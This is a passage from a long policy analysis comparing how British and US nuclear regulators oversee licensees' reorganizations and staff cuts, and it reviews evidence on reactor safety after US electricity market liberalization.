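In its 2004 paper, the NEA accepted much of this objection. It thought that examining every proposal would waste the regulator's time and interfere with the company's management, and it warned regulators not to take responsibility for a change away from the company, or appear to do so. It wanted the regulator to concentrate on the company's procedure instead. The regulator would state publicly what a good procedure should contain, leave the company to decide the details of each reorganization, and sample some proposals to see whether the procedure works. The two would also agree in advance which changes are serious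 enough to need consent, so that harmless or beneficial changes could go ahead without delay.

The NEA also advised that inspectors can talk to a company's staff and explain the regulatory process, but should not undermine its managers. Regulators should be similarly restrained when giving guidance, since their suggestions can easily become requirements in practice.

The British version largely answers the complaint about delay, because companies handle most minor changes without waiting for ONR, and ONR expects few proposals to reach the top category. It does less to answer the complaint about responsibility, because the changes that still need consent are the ones that could do most harm. The licensee is clearly responsible in law, and ONR says that it "retains an absolute responsibility for nuclear safety". It is harder to know whether directors feel as responsible after ONR has agreed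 to their plan.

A weakness of regulating the procedure is that a company may produce the right documents without thinking hard about the risks. The "rudimentary observance" at Sellafield suggests this can happen. Sampling can expose it, but only if inspectors look beyond the paperwork.

Still, a regulator that stayed out of these decisions would usually learn of a mistake only after staff had left, and the NEA pointed out that it may then be difficult to put right. A delay of a few weeks does little harm in comparison. This argument is strongest for large cuts in scarce skills and weak for ordinary changes of reporting line, which is a good reason to require consent only for such cuts.

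### The regulator's own staff

The inspectorate took on this work in the early 2000s, when it was itself short of inspectors. Williams told the parliamentary committee that the inspectorate had reorganized internally, was assessing the demands on it and was recruiting. The work also called for different skills, and the NEA advised regulators to develop their own understanding of safety management and organizations, which few people learn by training as reactor engineers.

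A shortage of inspectors delays Category 1 changes, because they cannot proceed without ONR's agreement. A Category 2 change waits for agreement only if ONR asks to review it during the notice period, so a significant staff cut could go ahead with little outside scrutiny if nobody at ONR has time to read the proposal properly.

Staffing is still a concern. According to Salisbury CND, an anti-nuclear campaign group, ONR's annual report listed its own "insufficient organisational capability" as a growing strategic risk (*Problems with Regulator*, 2025). The taskforce considered a temporary increase in ONR's capacity, but it also found the whole sector short of experienced people, so ONR and the companies it regulates may be competing for the same specialists. ONR also has more work coming. Its chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, said in S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory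 certainty* (2026) that it needed to become more agile because of the number of reactors planned in Britain.

One remedy is to drop controls that achieve little. ONR withdrew 98 formal requirements, called specifications, from former Magnox sites that are being dismantled, and reported that this saved time for both itself and the licensee. This makes sense at sites where the hazard has fallen, and it lets inspectors spend more time on sites where a reorganization could do more harm.

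### Other industries and other countries

Britain regulates organizational change more closely in nuclear power than in its other hazardous industries. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017), by two safety engineers at the consultancy Atkins, compares the rules. An offshore oil operator must revise its safety case after a significant organizational change, and the operator of a large chemical site must consider whether to revise its safety report, but neither faces specific rules on how to manage the change itself. Tait and Whitehead concluded that only the nuclear industry had a strict framework for this. Their account of the railways partly qualifies that conclusion, because main-line operators must follow a European method of risk assessment for significant changes, including organizational ones.

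Nuclear regulators in western Europe have agreed on common expectations through the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association. Its 2020 reference levels for existing reactors, which ONR quotes, require a licensee to justify and document its structure and to reassess it when a change might be significant for safety. The licensee must also keep enough competent staff in-house to understand the plant's licensing basis and judge contractors' safety work. These passages overlap considerably with the first two clauses of Condition 36, but they do not give the regulator the power to halt a reorganization.

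The NEA left that question to each country. It noted that some regulators might want companies to get their agreement before a major change, and that the right approach depended on a country's laws, its style of licensing and how many qualified staff the regulator had. Specialists from the Belgian, Spanish and American nuclear safety bodies, which worked under quite different systems, helped edit the paper.

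## How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles organizational change

The United States has no general rule on organizational change like Britain's Condition 36. An American licensee can merge its engineering departments or lay off a third of its safety analysts without grading the change, writing a justification or waiting for the NRC's consent. The NRC instead has separate rules, most of them written for other purposes, that cover who owns the plant, who is in the control room, who checks quality and how long some people may work.

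The NRC can demand written answers from a licensee, issue orders and, as a last resort, shut a plant down. But it does not routinely require licensees to show, before people leave, that the organization will still cope, as British companies must.

### Consent when a licence changes hands

The closest American equivalent to British consent is section 50.80 of the NRC's regulations, which bars anyone from transferring a reactor licence, directly or indirectly, unless the NRC agrees in writing. According to the NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1997), its staff check whether the licensee will keep adequate technical qualifications, control over the plant and enough money to run and dismantle it. Some in the industry wanted the NRC to exempt holding companies, or at most to treat silence from the NRC as consent. The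 NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow this.

The rule also covers changes in the companies that own a licensee. In July 2000 AmerGen, a joint venture half-owned by British Energy, applied for approval because its other owner, PECO Energy, was to become part of a new company, Exelon. The NRC's *Order Approving Application Regarding Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2000) treats this as an indirect transfer, although AmerGen remained the licensee. AmerGen could have cut its engineering staff heavily without applying for approval, as long as it followed the NRC's other rules.

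Before approving a license transfer, the NRC conducts a financial and a technical review of the new organization. The financial review, under section 50.33(f), exempts regulated utilities because the NRC assumed in 1984 that state commissions would let them recover the cost of safe operation. A company that sells power at market prices must estimate its operating costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from. For the technical review, NRC staff use chapter 13 of their Standard Review Plan, which covers management, technical support and the operating organization. The plan is staff guidance for judging applications. It does not bind licensees and has little effect after the NRC approves the transfer.

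Since 1998, the NRC has required licensees to report on their decommissioning funds at least every two years, according to the agency's summary of its work on deregulation. No rule requires a similar report on how many engineers a licensee still employs, or in which fields.

### Crews, working hours and quality assurance

Section 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. If such a plant runs six crews and employs 800 people, to take invented but plausible figures, the rule protects

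6 × 4 = 24 posts, or 24 ÷ 800 = 3 percent of the staff

Any inspector can check compliance with this rule by counting staff. But the rule does not protect staff outside the control room, and the savings owners sought in the 1990s had to come mostly from them.

The work-hour limits in Part 26, which licensees have had to follow since 2009, cover more people. They apply to operators, maintenance workers on equipment that matters for safety, guards, and some fire, chemistry and radiation staff. These people may not work more than 16 hours in any 24, or 72 hours in any seven days. A licensee can waive the limits only to deal with a threat to safety or security, and must record each waiver. An understaffed maintenance department will therefore eventually run into the limits. The limits generally don't cover engineers who work on safety analyses in an office, though much of the unrecorded overtime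 at British Energy was in technical centres.

A licensee's quality assurance programme checks that design, purchasing, maintenance and testing meet requirements. The NRC accepts a written description of each programme. Under section 50.54(a), the licensee may change the description without asking the NRC first, unless the change reduces its commitments. If the NRC does not answer a request within 60 days, the rule treats the change as accepted. The NRC ruled out this kind of silent consent for licence transfers.

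This control works well against reorganizations that weaken the authority or independence of quality assurance staff. Section 50.54(a) lets a licensee reorganize without asking the NRC if these staff keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule. An American licensee that put them under a production manager could therefore have to ask first. British Energy's procedure was similar in giving its top grade to downgrading the head of safety. Section 50.54(a) does not help if the quality assurance department stays the same but the engineers whose work it checks leave.

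The last of these controls is in the technical specifications, which form part of the licence. These are mostly operating limits for the plant, but one section, the administrative controls, covers management. The specifications for GPU Nuclear's Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey once included organization charts for the plant and the company's head office, so changing a chart meant amending the licence. In 1988 the NRC told licensees they could remove the charts, because the amendments took up time and did little for safety.

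American licensees had thus needed consent for some reorganizations, but the organization charts were a poor guide to which ones mattered. A licensee could need an amendment to change a reporting line, but not to lose five engineers too junior to appear on the chart. The remaining requirements are more general, and oblige licensees to define lines of authority and keep minimum crews and qualifications. Some changes still need approval. In May 2016, as Exelon prepared to close Oyster Creek permanently, it had to apply for an amendment to the plant's organization, staffing and training requirements, and the NRC sent back questions.

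### Why the plant-change rule rarely applies

American licensees have a well-established procedure, section 50.59, for deciding whether they can change a plant without NRC approval. On the face of it, a reorganization could go through the same procedure, as INSAG recommended.

The rule applies to changes in the plant or its procedures as the Final Safety Analysis Report describes them, and to tests that the report does not describe. The licensee first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications. It then answers eight questions. Would an accident or equipment failure become more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse? Could a new type of accident occur, or a failure with a new result? Would the change alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or depart from an approved method of analysis? If every answer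 is no, the licensee may make the change and keeps a record of it. New equipment for reducing the volume of radioactive waste would generally be allowed under this process, according to the NRC's review of industry mergers (2001).

Most reorganizations are never assessed against the eight questions, because "the plant" here means its equipment and the analyses behind it, and "procedures" means mainly those for operating the equipment. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 excludes managerial and administrative procedures, even when the safety analysis report describes them.

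However, a licensee has to evaluate an organizational change that affects an assumption in the safety analysis. For example, the analysis might assume that a worker will close a valve by hand within twenty minutes of an alarm, when a smaller crew would take thirty. Restructuring could also have technical effects outside the plant. One commenter on the 1997 policy wanted the NRC to support using section 50.59 to judge whether a new independent operator of the electricity grid raised a safety question.

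The table sets out what all these controls cover.

| Control | When it applies | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial review, 50.33(f) | Licence applications and transfers; owners that stop being regulated utilities | An owner without enough money | A solvent owner that spends too little on staff |
| Transfer consent, 50.80 | New owner, operator or parent company | An unqualified buyer | Reorganization under the same owner |
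| Standard Review Plan, chapter 13 | Mainly applications and transfers | Unqualified managers, unclear responsibilities | Later departures |
| Minimum crews, 50.54(m) | Every shift | Too few licensed operators | Everyone else |
| Work-hour limits, Part 26 | All the time | Overwork among operators, maintenance workers and guards | Overwork among office engineers |
| Quality assurance, 50.54(a) | Changes to the written programme | Loss of independence among those who check quality | Loss of expertise in other departments |
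| Administrative technical specifications | Changes to the licence's own wording | Lower minimum crews or qualifications | Changes that fit the general wording |
| Plant-change rule, 50.59 | Changes to equipment, operating procedures or analyses | A staff cut that affects an assumption in the analysis | Most reorganizations |

In the United States, the hypothetical company could probably release three of its ten safety analysts without triggering any of them. Its owner would stay the same, and the analysts do not operate the reactor, maintain equipment or check quality. The safety analysis would still be valid on the day they left. The NRC might learn of the lost expertise only when an inspector questioned a late or faulty calculation.

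### The 1997 policy statement

The NRC considered whether competition called for further measures. It published a draft policy in September 1996 and received 32 comments, 14 of them from licensees or their representatives and five from public interest groups. Licensees thought the NRC was overstating the danger. Several argued that having to sell its power gives a plant good reason to maintain its equipment. One commenter accepted this for the near term but thought the incentive would weaken as a plant aged and had fewer years left to earn back the cost of maintenance.

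The critics wanted rules. One proposal would have limited a reactor to 18 months between refuellings and required each refuelling shutdown to last at least 250 hours, so that owners could not gain by rushing. Another would have required the NRC to review every licensee's finances every two to five years. A consultant complained that the draft avoided the main question of whether competition was compatible with public safety at all.

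In the final statement, the NRC answered that competition did not rule out adequate protection, and that its existing framework was "generally sufficient, at this time". It acknowledged that cuts in manpower and training were a continuing concern, but left them to its ordinary safety programmes because it thought such problems could arise with or without competition. The NRC summarised the policy in four commitments, which did not mention staffing. It would continue its financial, decommissioning and antitrust reviews, identify all plant owners, work with the authorities that set electricity rates, and reconsider whether its rules were still adequate.

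The NRC preferred to rely on inspection, mainly because it had found no consistent relationship between a licensee's financial health and general indicators of safety. That is a fair argument against using a company's accounts to judge its safety, but a weaker one against looking at staff cuts, since a financially healthy company can also cut its engineers. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC at the time, later said that licensees who planned to be lean needed "an integrated plan that keeps safety as the first priority", as Nuclear Engineering International reported, but no NRC rule required them to write one.

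### Oyster Creek and the British audit

The sale of Oyster Creek tested how much the NRC wanted to know about a buyer's record of cutting staff. GPU Nuclear and AmerGen applied jointly on 5 November 1999 to transfer Oyster Creek's licence to AmerGen, which was buying the plant for $10 million. That spring, British inspectors had audited British Energy, which owned half of AmerGen.

The group, usually called NIRS, asked for a hearing on 5 January 2000. It first filed the leaked draft of the British audit. The NRC's secretary hesitated to make the draft public because each page carried a commercial restriction. On 25 February NIRS added the final version but still wanted to rely on the draft.

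Lawyers for the two companies objected that neither version dealt with AmerGen or the Oyster Creek organization. NIRS's *Petition to Intervene in License Transfer Proceeding for the Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station* (2000) calls this argument disingenuous. AmerGen was two years old and had almost no operating record, so it was asking the NRC to rely on PECO's experience. NIRS argued that if one owner's record counted as evidence of whether AmerGen could run a plant, the other owner's should count too. It also claimed that AmerGen had already made large layoffs.

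NIRS had the stronger argument on relevance, because the audit was evidence of how one of AmerGen's owners had behaved under commercial pressure in Britain. But the audit would not have settled the case, since it could not show what AmerGen would do in New Jersey. British Energy also had less influence over the plant than its half share suggests. AmerGen's chief executive, who was also its chief nuclear officer, was American, and AmerGen had told the NRC in earlier transfers that its British president would deal with matters such as acquisitions, not plant operations.

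On 3 May 2000 the Commission denied the request for a hearing. It accepted that NIRS had standing, meaning a sufficient interest in the outcome, but found that none of the issues it raised was admissible, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2000). To be admissible in a transfer case, an issue must fall within the scope of the proceeding and be relevant to a finding the NRC has to make, and the petitioner must offer enough facts or expert opinion to show a genuine dispute. The ruling therefore ended the case before anyone had to answer the audit's findings at a hearing.

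Such refusals were common that year. The NRC's *Commission Orders for 2000* (2000) lists denials in the transfers of Millstone, Vermont Yankee, and Monticello and Prairie Island, but in November the Commission granted a hearing on the sale of FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3.

NRC staff had been reviewing the sale in parallel. On 6 June, Pastis (2000) sent the companies the staff's evaluation and approval in *Oyster Creek Nuclear Power Station*. The NRC (2000) announced the decision two days later and named foreign ownership, decommissioning funds, insurance, and technical and financial qualifications as the main issues.

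The financial review was thorough. AmerGen had a buyer for all of the plant's power until March 2003 and would then sell at market prices. The staff worked out how far the price could fall before the plant only broke even, and concluded that forecasting the actual price was too speculative to be useful. They relied partly on a promise by the two owners to provide up to $200 million if AmerGen ran short. Six months of operation at Oyster Creek cost about $60 million, so the promise would cover one such plant for

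200 ÷ 60 × 6 = 20 months

But AmerGen had applied for the licences of four plants. If each plant had the same costs, the money would last five months. The staff made AmerGen's access to the money a licence condition, but said they had not determined whether it would cover shutting down several reactors at once.

The technical review was mostly about managers. AmerGen said it would offer jobs to most of the plant's staff and to selected people at GPU's head office, and that site personnel would stay essentially unchanged. It named four outsiders for senior posts and sent their résumés. NRC staff then asked whether each newcomer would belong to the corporate or the plant organization, what two of the directors would do, and what the new senior vice president was responsible for and who reported to whom. None of these questions was about how many engineers would remain or how much work they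 would have. Pastis and colleagues noted that, as a general rule, "new personnel do not require prior approval by the NRC".

In one respect the NRC did control AmerGen's organization closely. American law bars foreign control of a reactor, so the company's agreement gave its American chairman the deciding vote on "safety issues" when the management committee was split. The NRC made this a licence condition, and AmerGen could not materially change it without written consent. The agreement defined safety issues broadly, to include compliance with NRC rules and the prevention of accidents, but excluded matters that were not primarily about nuclear safety, such as spending to improve a plant's economic performance. A staff cut that broke no rule could have been hard to classify, since the chairman might have treated it as a safety issue and the British members as a business decision.

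### Oversight by indicators and inspection

While the Oyster Creek case was pending, the NRC was changing how it assessed licensed plants. In April 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process nationwide. Until then, its managers had given plants broad periodic grades and kept a "watch list" of the worst, a system licensees criticized as subjective. Under the new process, licensees report a fixed set of performance indicators each quarter, and inspectors examine what the indicators do not cover. Each indicator and inspection finding gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red, and a published table sets out how the NRC responds to each combination.

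The indicators mostly record events and the condition of equipment. One counts unplanned shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of reactor operation, roughly a year at a plant that runs 80 percent of the time. It changes from green to white only above three, so a plant could go from one unplanned shutdown a year to three and stay green. None of the indicators measures how many specialists have left or how far behind the safety analyses are.

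Much therefore depends on the inspectors, and the NRC was cutting their number. It had kept one more inspector at each site than the site had reactors. In February 2000 it decided to end this policy at sites with two or three reactors, though single-reactor sites kept two inspectors. Public Citizen's *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000) put the cut at about three dozen posts, or 20 percent of on-site inspectors. The NRC argued that plants had become safer. Public Citizen, a campaign group, also cited a trade newsletter's report of an internal survey in which almost 45 percent of the NRC's regional staff doubted that the new process would catch a decline before safety margins had shrunk significantly. Only 19 percent believed it would work. The survey was taken before the national launch, so it shows only what staff expected.

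In 2001 the NRC's staff looked again at the possible effects of competition and mergers. They expected companies to combine duplicate functions, "optimize staff size" and perhaps use more contractors. They thought that efficient plants were often the safest, but that excessive cost-cutting could harm safety in the longer term, and that the NRC might need new kinds of expertise to notice this. They still recommended no special follow-up beyond monitoring the findings of the existing oversight process.

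### "Change management" in the safety culture guidance

NRC documents treat "change management" as part of safety culture. In 2006 the NRC added organizational change to the subjects its inspectors could consider at plants that already had performance problems. It described good practice as a systematic process for planning major changes in structure, leadership or resources and evaluating their effects on safety. Change management has been part of the ordinary oversight process since 2014. Under the current wording, leaders should use a systematic process for evaluating and implementing change so that nuclear safety remains the overriding priority.

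That is close to what INSAG-18 recommends, but the NRC's 2011 safety culture policy sets out expectations and is not a regulation, so an inspector cannot cite a company for failing to meet it. The inspector must first find some other failing. If two maintenance planning groups merge and, in the confusion, nobody schedules a required test of an emergency pump, the finding is about the missed test, and the inspector can record poor change management as its cause. If the merger is just as badly planned but no test is missed, the inspector may well have no finding to make.

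A series of findings with the same cause can still alert the NRC to a pattern and pressure managers to correct it, but usually only after the reorganization is over.

### Responsibility and late warnings

The first argument for the American approach is that it keeps responsibility with the licensee. A licensee that reorganizes without asking the regulator cannot blame it afterwards, as a British licensee might try to. Nils Diaz, then an NRC commissioner, argued that the agency should protect the public in a way that did not "unnecessarily impede" the industry's efforts to be competitive, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On this view, the regulator should judge the results of how a company arranges its departments rather than the arrangement itself.

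The approach also makes regulation more predictable. A manager can look up the minimum crew or the work-hour limit, whereas the British standard of "adequate" human resources depends on an inspector's judgement. The NRC had tried approving organization charts and found it a waste of effort. Its backfit rule also makes it hard to add new requirements. Unless a measure is needed for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules, the NRC has to show that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. A general rule on reorganizations might well fail that test, because nobody can calculate how much risk it would remove.

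The main argument against the approach is that it reveals problems late. At British Energy, an American-style indicator of automatic shutdowns would have stayed green throughout the staff cuts. The British inspectors found the problem largely by interviewing people. NRC inspectors don't rely on indicators alone either, since they also interview people and examine engineering work in detail. But they mostly look for failings in the work, and a team that has just lost its second criticality specialist may not have made any mistakes yet.

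A related drawback of predictable rules is that an owner knows exactly which posts are protected, so one who needs savings has a reason to find them elsewhere. The NRC counts operators because it is easy to check whether a shift has enough of them, but engineering expertise is much harder to measure.

The American approach therefore seems adequate for the control room and for quality assurance, where the rules are firm and breaches show up quickly, but it is weak for technical support staff. A modest remedy would be to require licensees to notify the NRC, without needing its consent, before making a large cut in a safety-related specialty. Managers would remain fully responsible, and inspectors would know where to look before the staff left.

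### The overhaul of the NRC since May 2025

The NRC has since begun a large reorganization of its own. President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The order sets deadlines for licensing decisions and requires the NRC to revise its regulations broadly, with final rules due within 18 months. It also requires the agency to reorganize and cut staff, though teams that license new reactors may grow. The order calls for a less burdensome oversight process, which makes a new general rule on licensees' reorganizations unlikely for now. The separate rules that touch on organization could also be revised.

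Staff reductions were under discussion before the order. *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reports that in March 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, described a plan to shrink the workforce through attrition while moving resources towards new reactors. Attrition avoids dismissals, but nobody chooses which skills are lost, so a regulator that shrinks this way needs a baseline as much as a licensee does.

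The formal reorganization began on 4 February 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) links it to Order 14300 and an earlier order on cutting the federal workforce. World Nuclear News' *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launches reorganisation* reports that the new chairman, Ho Nieh, expected faster decisions and more consistent safety programmes across the NRC's regional offices. The NRC gave itself 60 days to produce an organization chart and a change management plan, and aimed to finish the reorganization by the end of September. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, said the agency would stay focused on the safety of operating plants.

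By May the NRC had settled the main features of its reorganization. A new Office of Advanced Reactors is to promote the "expeditious review" of applications, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). The NRC is also combining its inspection functions and moving technical training from its personnel office to its research office. It has put a deputy executive director in charge of the transition. By law, the commissioners must approve changes to major offices, and only Congress can abolish offices created by statute.

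Parts of the NRC's reorganization resemble good practice for a nuclear licensee, with a named person accountable for the change and a written plan for managing it. The order of events is less reassuring, because the NRC announced the reorganization before it started writing the plan, whereas the NEA's procedure has a company establish its baseline and assess the risks before committing to a change. The NRC may have done some of that work before the announcement.

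Supporters of reform have also raised the issue of staffing. Judi Greenwald, head of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, wrote in January 2026 that adequate staffing was essential during the restructuring (Power Magazine, 2026). The NRC's commissioners made a similar point about a smaller reorganization in 1998. They warned that moving and cutting staff "could result in an imbalance of skills" and told managers to keep critical positions filled (Hoyle, *Staff Requirements*, 1998).

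The risk is probably greater for the NRC than for a regulator that examines reorganizations in advance. An American licensee does not have to explain a cut in its engineering staff beforehand, so the NRC depends on experienced inspectors to recognize the effects. If those inspectors retire or move to licensing work, the number of green indicators could stay the same. Too little time has passed since the February announcement to tell whether that is happening.

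## What happened to safety after liberalization

When US states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that depended on market prices. The other half stayed with owners that still charged rates set by a state commission or public body. Both groups answered to the same safety regulator, so economists could compare their records. They found no general decline in safety at the reactors that changed hands, though the evidence that safety improved is weak. But investigators of individual plants found serious failures under cost pressure, including some at companies with no competitors.

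### Reactors that changed hands

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference in differences. It compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the unsold ones, so that improvements across the whole industry cancel out. Suppose that sold reactors went from 1.2 events a year to 0.7, while unsold reactors went from 1.1 to 0.8. The estimated effect of the sale is then

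(0.7 − 1.2) − (0.8 − 1.1) = −0.2 events a year

These numbers are invented. Hausman also allowed for differences in the reactors' technology and size. The median sale took place in 2001.

Hausman used four main measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and the radiation dose that workers received. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. She wrote in the journal abstract that safety improved, but in a summary for general readers she wrote more cautiously that the sold reactors' record was "if anything" better. She called the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare, although the results held up under several versions of the analysis.

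A rough calculation shows how much noise to expect. Suppose each group has 50 reactors and each reactor has one event a year. In eight years a group records about 400 events, and chance alone typically moves that total by √400 = 20, or 5 percent. The comparison uses four such totals, one for each group before the sales and one for each group after, so the typical error in the result is about

√4 × 5 = 10 percent

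An analyst would struggle to tell a real improvement or deterioration of less than about 20 percent from luck.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found much smaller and less significant effects. When they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. The safety benefit is not a secure finding, because its statistical significance depends on two years of data. But Lei and Tsai disputed only how much safety had improved, and did not report that it had become worse.

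Better data on events would not remove the comparison's other limits. The reactors that were sold were not chosen at random. Moody's, the credit rating agency, thought skilled operators would gain by buying even mediocre plants and making them more efficient, according to a 2001 study for the NRC by Bier and colleagues. If buyers picked plants that had just had a few bad years, some of those plants would have improved under any owner. The buyers were also often large specialist companies, so an improvement might have come from their experience rather than from competition. The unsold reactors were an imperfect comparison group because some regulated utilities had been cutting costs for years in expectation of competition.

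The measures also need interpretation. Workers receive much of their radiation dose while a reactor is shut down for maintenance, so a lower dose can mean that managers planned the work better or that staff did less maintenance.

### Why a reliable plant can be a safer one

The evidence on output is much stronger. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance improved by about 10 percent at the reactors that utilities sold, mainly because those reactors spent less time shut down. The study used monthly records from 1970 to 2009 and daily records from 1999 onwards. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, reproduced the increase in output.

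Davis and Wolfram valued the additional electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. Hausman put the amount at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours. Together the two figures imply a price of about 6.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which a reactor of 1,000 megawatts earns

1,000,000 kW × $0.0625 = $62,500 an hour

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) gives a profit of about $120,000 for each extra hour that a typical plant runs, which is plausible if the plant has two reactors.

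This gives an owner a strong reason to pay for good maintenance. A hundred engineers at $150,000 a year each cost $15 million, which the reactor earns in ten days. An owner who believes those engineers prevent more than ten days of lost output a year will want to keep them. Under the old system, the owner had less to lose because customers often bore much of the cost of an outage. Hausman thought the stronger incentive was why output and safety could improve together. The owners in Davis and Wolfram's data spent about 14 percent of the revenue from the extra output on the higher operating costs and new equipment needed to produce it.

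The incentive works well for a worn pump that will soon stop the reactor. It works badly for knowledge that nobody will need for years. Suppose that cutting ten engineering posts saves $1.5 million a year but creates a 5 percent chance of a $500 million shutdown in fifteen years' time. An owner who discounts future money at 10 percent a year values that risk today at

0.05 × $500 million ÷ 1.1¹⁵ ≈ $6 million

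The salaries saved over the same fifteen years are worth about $11 million today, so the cut looks profitable even to an owner who knows the risk exactly. A manager who expects to leave within five years may give the risk less weight.

Hausman also noted that the result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because the owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited and the profit motive alone gives too little protection. The result may not hold at a plant that is about to close, because its owner has little future income to protect.

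Closure has since become a real prospect for many owners. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied financial pressure on nuclear plants after a House committee asked about its possible effects on safety. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) counts 13 American reactors that had shut down since 2013. Eight were in competitive markets, one was in a mixed market and four had regulated rates. Of the 94 reactors still running in August 2025, 30 were in competitive markets and 55 had regulated rates. Owners in competitive markets had therefore closed about one reactor in five, compared with about one in fifteen where rates were regulated. GAO did not test whether safety had suffered at the plants that were losing money. Hausman's findings are weak evidence about those plants, because the period she studied was mostly one of high profits.

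Liberalization did not consistently raise reactor output. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) covers reactors in 38 countries and records whether each one's owner also ran the grid, was public or private, and sold into a competitive wholesale market. It found large improvements in reliability after liberalization in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. American reactors also outperformed those in countries that had liberalized earlier and more thoroughly. Competition therefore cannot fully explain the American results, and the incentive to run a plant well may achieve little if the plant's design or management limits its performance.

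### What event counts leave out

A major accident is too rare for this kind of comparison. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents worldwide, covers only events that were costly or otherwise serious. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimates their rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, well below the rate in the 1970s. At the middle of that range, fifty reactors would have

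50 × 10 × 0.0025 = 1.25 events in ten years

If a change of ownership doubled the risk, the expected number of events would be 2.5, but there would still be a 29 percent chance of seeing one or none.

Analysts therefore count smaller events and assume, as Hausman did openly, that fewer of them means a lower risk of disaster. The assumption is reasonable because many accidents begin with a minor fault, but how often faults occur is a separate matter from how far they develop. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70 percent after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, while the distribution of severe losses among the remaining incidents did not change significantly. Operators had become better at preventing incidents, but apparently no better at stopping them from getting worse. This finding is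 also uncertain because there were few severe cases. It matters here because experts in accident analysis do much of their work on stopping incidents from getting worse, and an initiating event is counted whether or not their knowledge then helps to contain it.

An average can also hide a few plants in trouble. Suppose 50 sold reactors each have one event a year. After the sale, 45 of them improve to 0.8 while five double to 2.0. The new average is

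(45 × 0.8 + 5 × 2.0) ÷ 50 = 0.92

The group has improved by 8 percent, although one reactor in ten has become much worse. An economist studying the effect of a policy may care mainly about the average, but an inspector has to find the five reactors that became much worse.

In June 2025 the NRC had 91 of the 94 American reactors in its best performance category and the other three in the next one. Officials from the NRC and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations told GAO that underinvestment in safety would probably show up in a plant's performance indicators. This is likely true of underinvestment in equipment such as pumps and valves, but no indicator tracks the loss of specialists.

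### Airlines, railways and British nuclear power

In 2001 American nuclear plants had too little experience of competition for Bier and colleagues to study its effects directly. They instead studied American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power, which had been liberalized earlier. They left out telecommunications because safety was secondary there, and trucking because it was less centralized and less technically sophisticated.

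The researchers reviewed the literature on each industry and then interviewed managers, union representatives and regulators, but did no statistical analysis of their own. Early contacts suggested other interviewees, and some companies were reluctant to discuss equipment failures or human error. The NRC had also asked the researchers to concentrate on possible harm. A long list of problems from such a study shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

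Even so, they found that airlines and railways generally had better safety records after deregulation. Airlines went longer between engine overhauls without more engine failures. Railways cut employment in half but spent five times as much each year on their track, and safety improved where it depended on track condition. In Britain, competition made nuclear managers pay closer attention to equipment reliability and compliance with the rules.

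The problems were mostly with people and organizations. Some airlines and railways merged so quickly that staff were confused about how to work, and safety suffered. Federal investigators named fatigue and understaffing as contributing factors in major railway accidents. Interviewees also suspected that railway staff were reporting fewer safety problems than they saw. In British nuclear power, research spending fell by well over half in six years, mainly because nobody expected to order new reactors. The cuts did not affect equipment in service, but they left fewer people who could investigate an unfamiliar fault.

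Bier and colleagues also found a link between financial difficulty and safety problems in the two transport industries, and it was strongest for small, unprofitable companies. Nobody had established what caused the link. A company short of money may cut maintenance, but poor management could also cause both the losses and the accidents.

They warned against crediting deregulation with all of the improvement. Aircraft had been getting safer for decades. Railways became more profitable once they could abandon routes that lost money, and their safety regulator was becoming more active. Subsidies protected the British nuclear industry in the years after privatization. They did not assume that American nuclear plants would share these advantages, without which deregulation might have done more harm.

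They expected mergers to help nuclear safety in the long run. A company with ten plants can afford specialists that a single-plant company can't, and it has more to lose if an accident anywhere leads regulators to act against the whole industry. The danger was greatest during the transition, when staff might not know which manager was responsible for a problem or how the new owners would react to it. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced the study, Bier thought it was still too soon to tell how the latest changes would affect safety.

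### Four failures

Northeast Utilities was a regulated monopoly when it ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut. By the end of March 1996, after an engineer had exposed refuelling practices that departed from the plant's licensing basis, all three reactors were out of service, and one never ran again. An NRC review team blamed managers who had left known problems unsolved for years and mistreated employees who raised concerns. The company had been holding down its nuclear costs, partly to prepare for competition, but Connecticut did not open its retail market until 2000.

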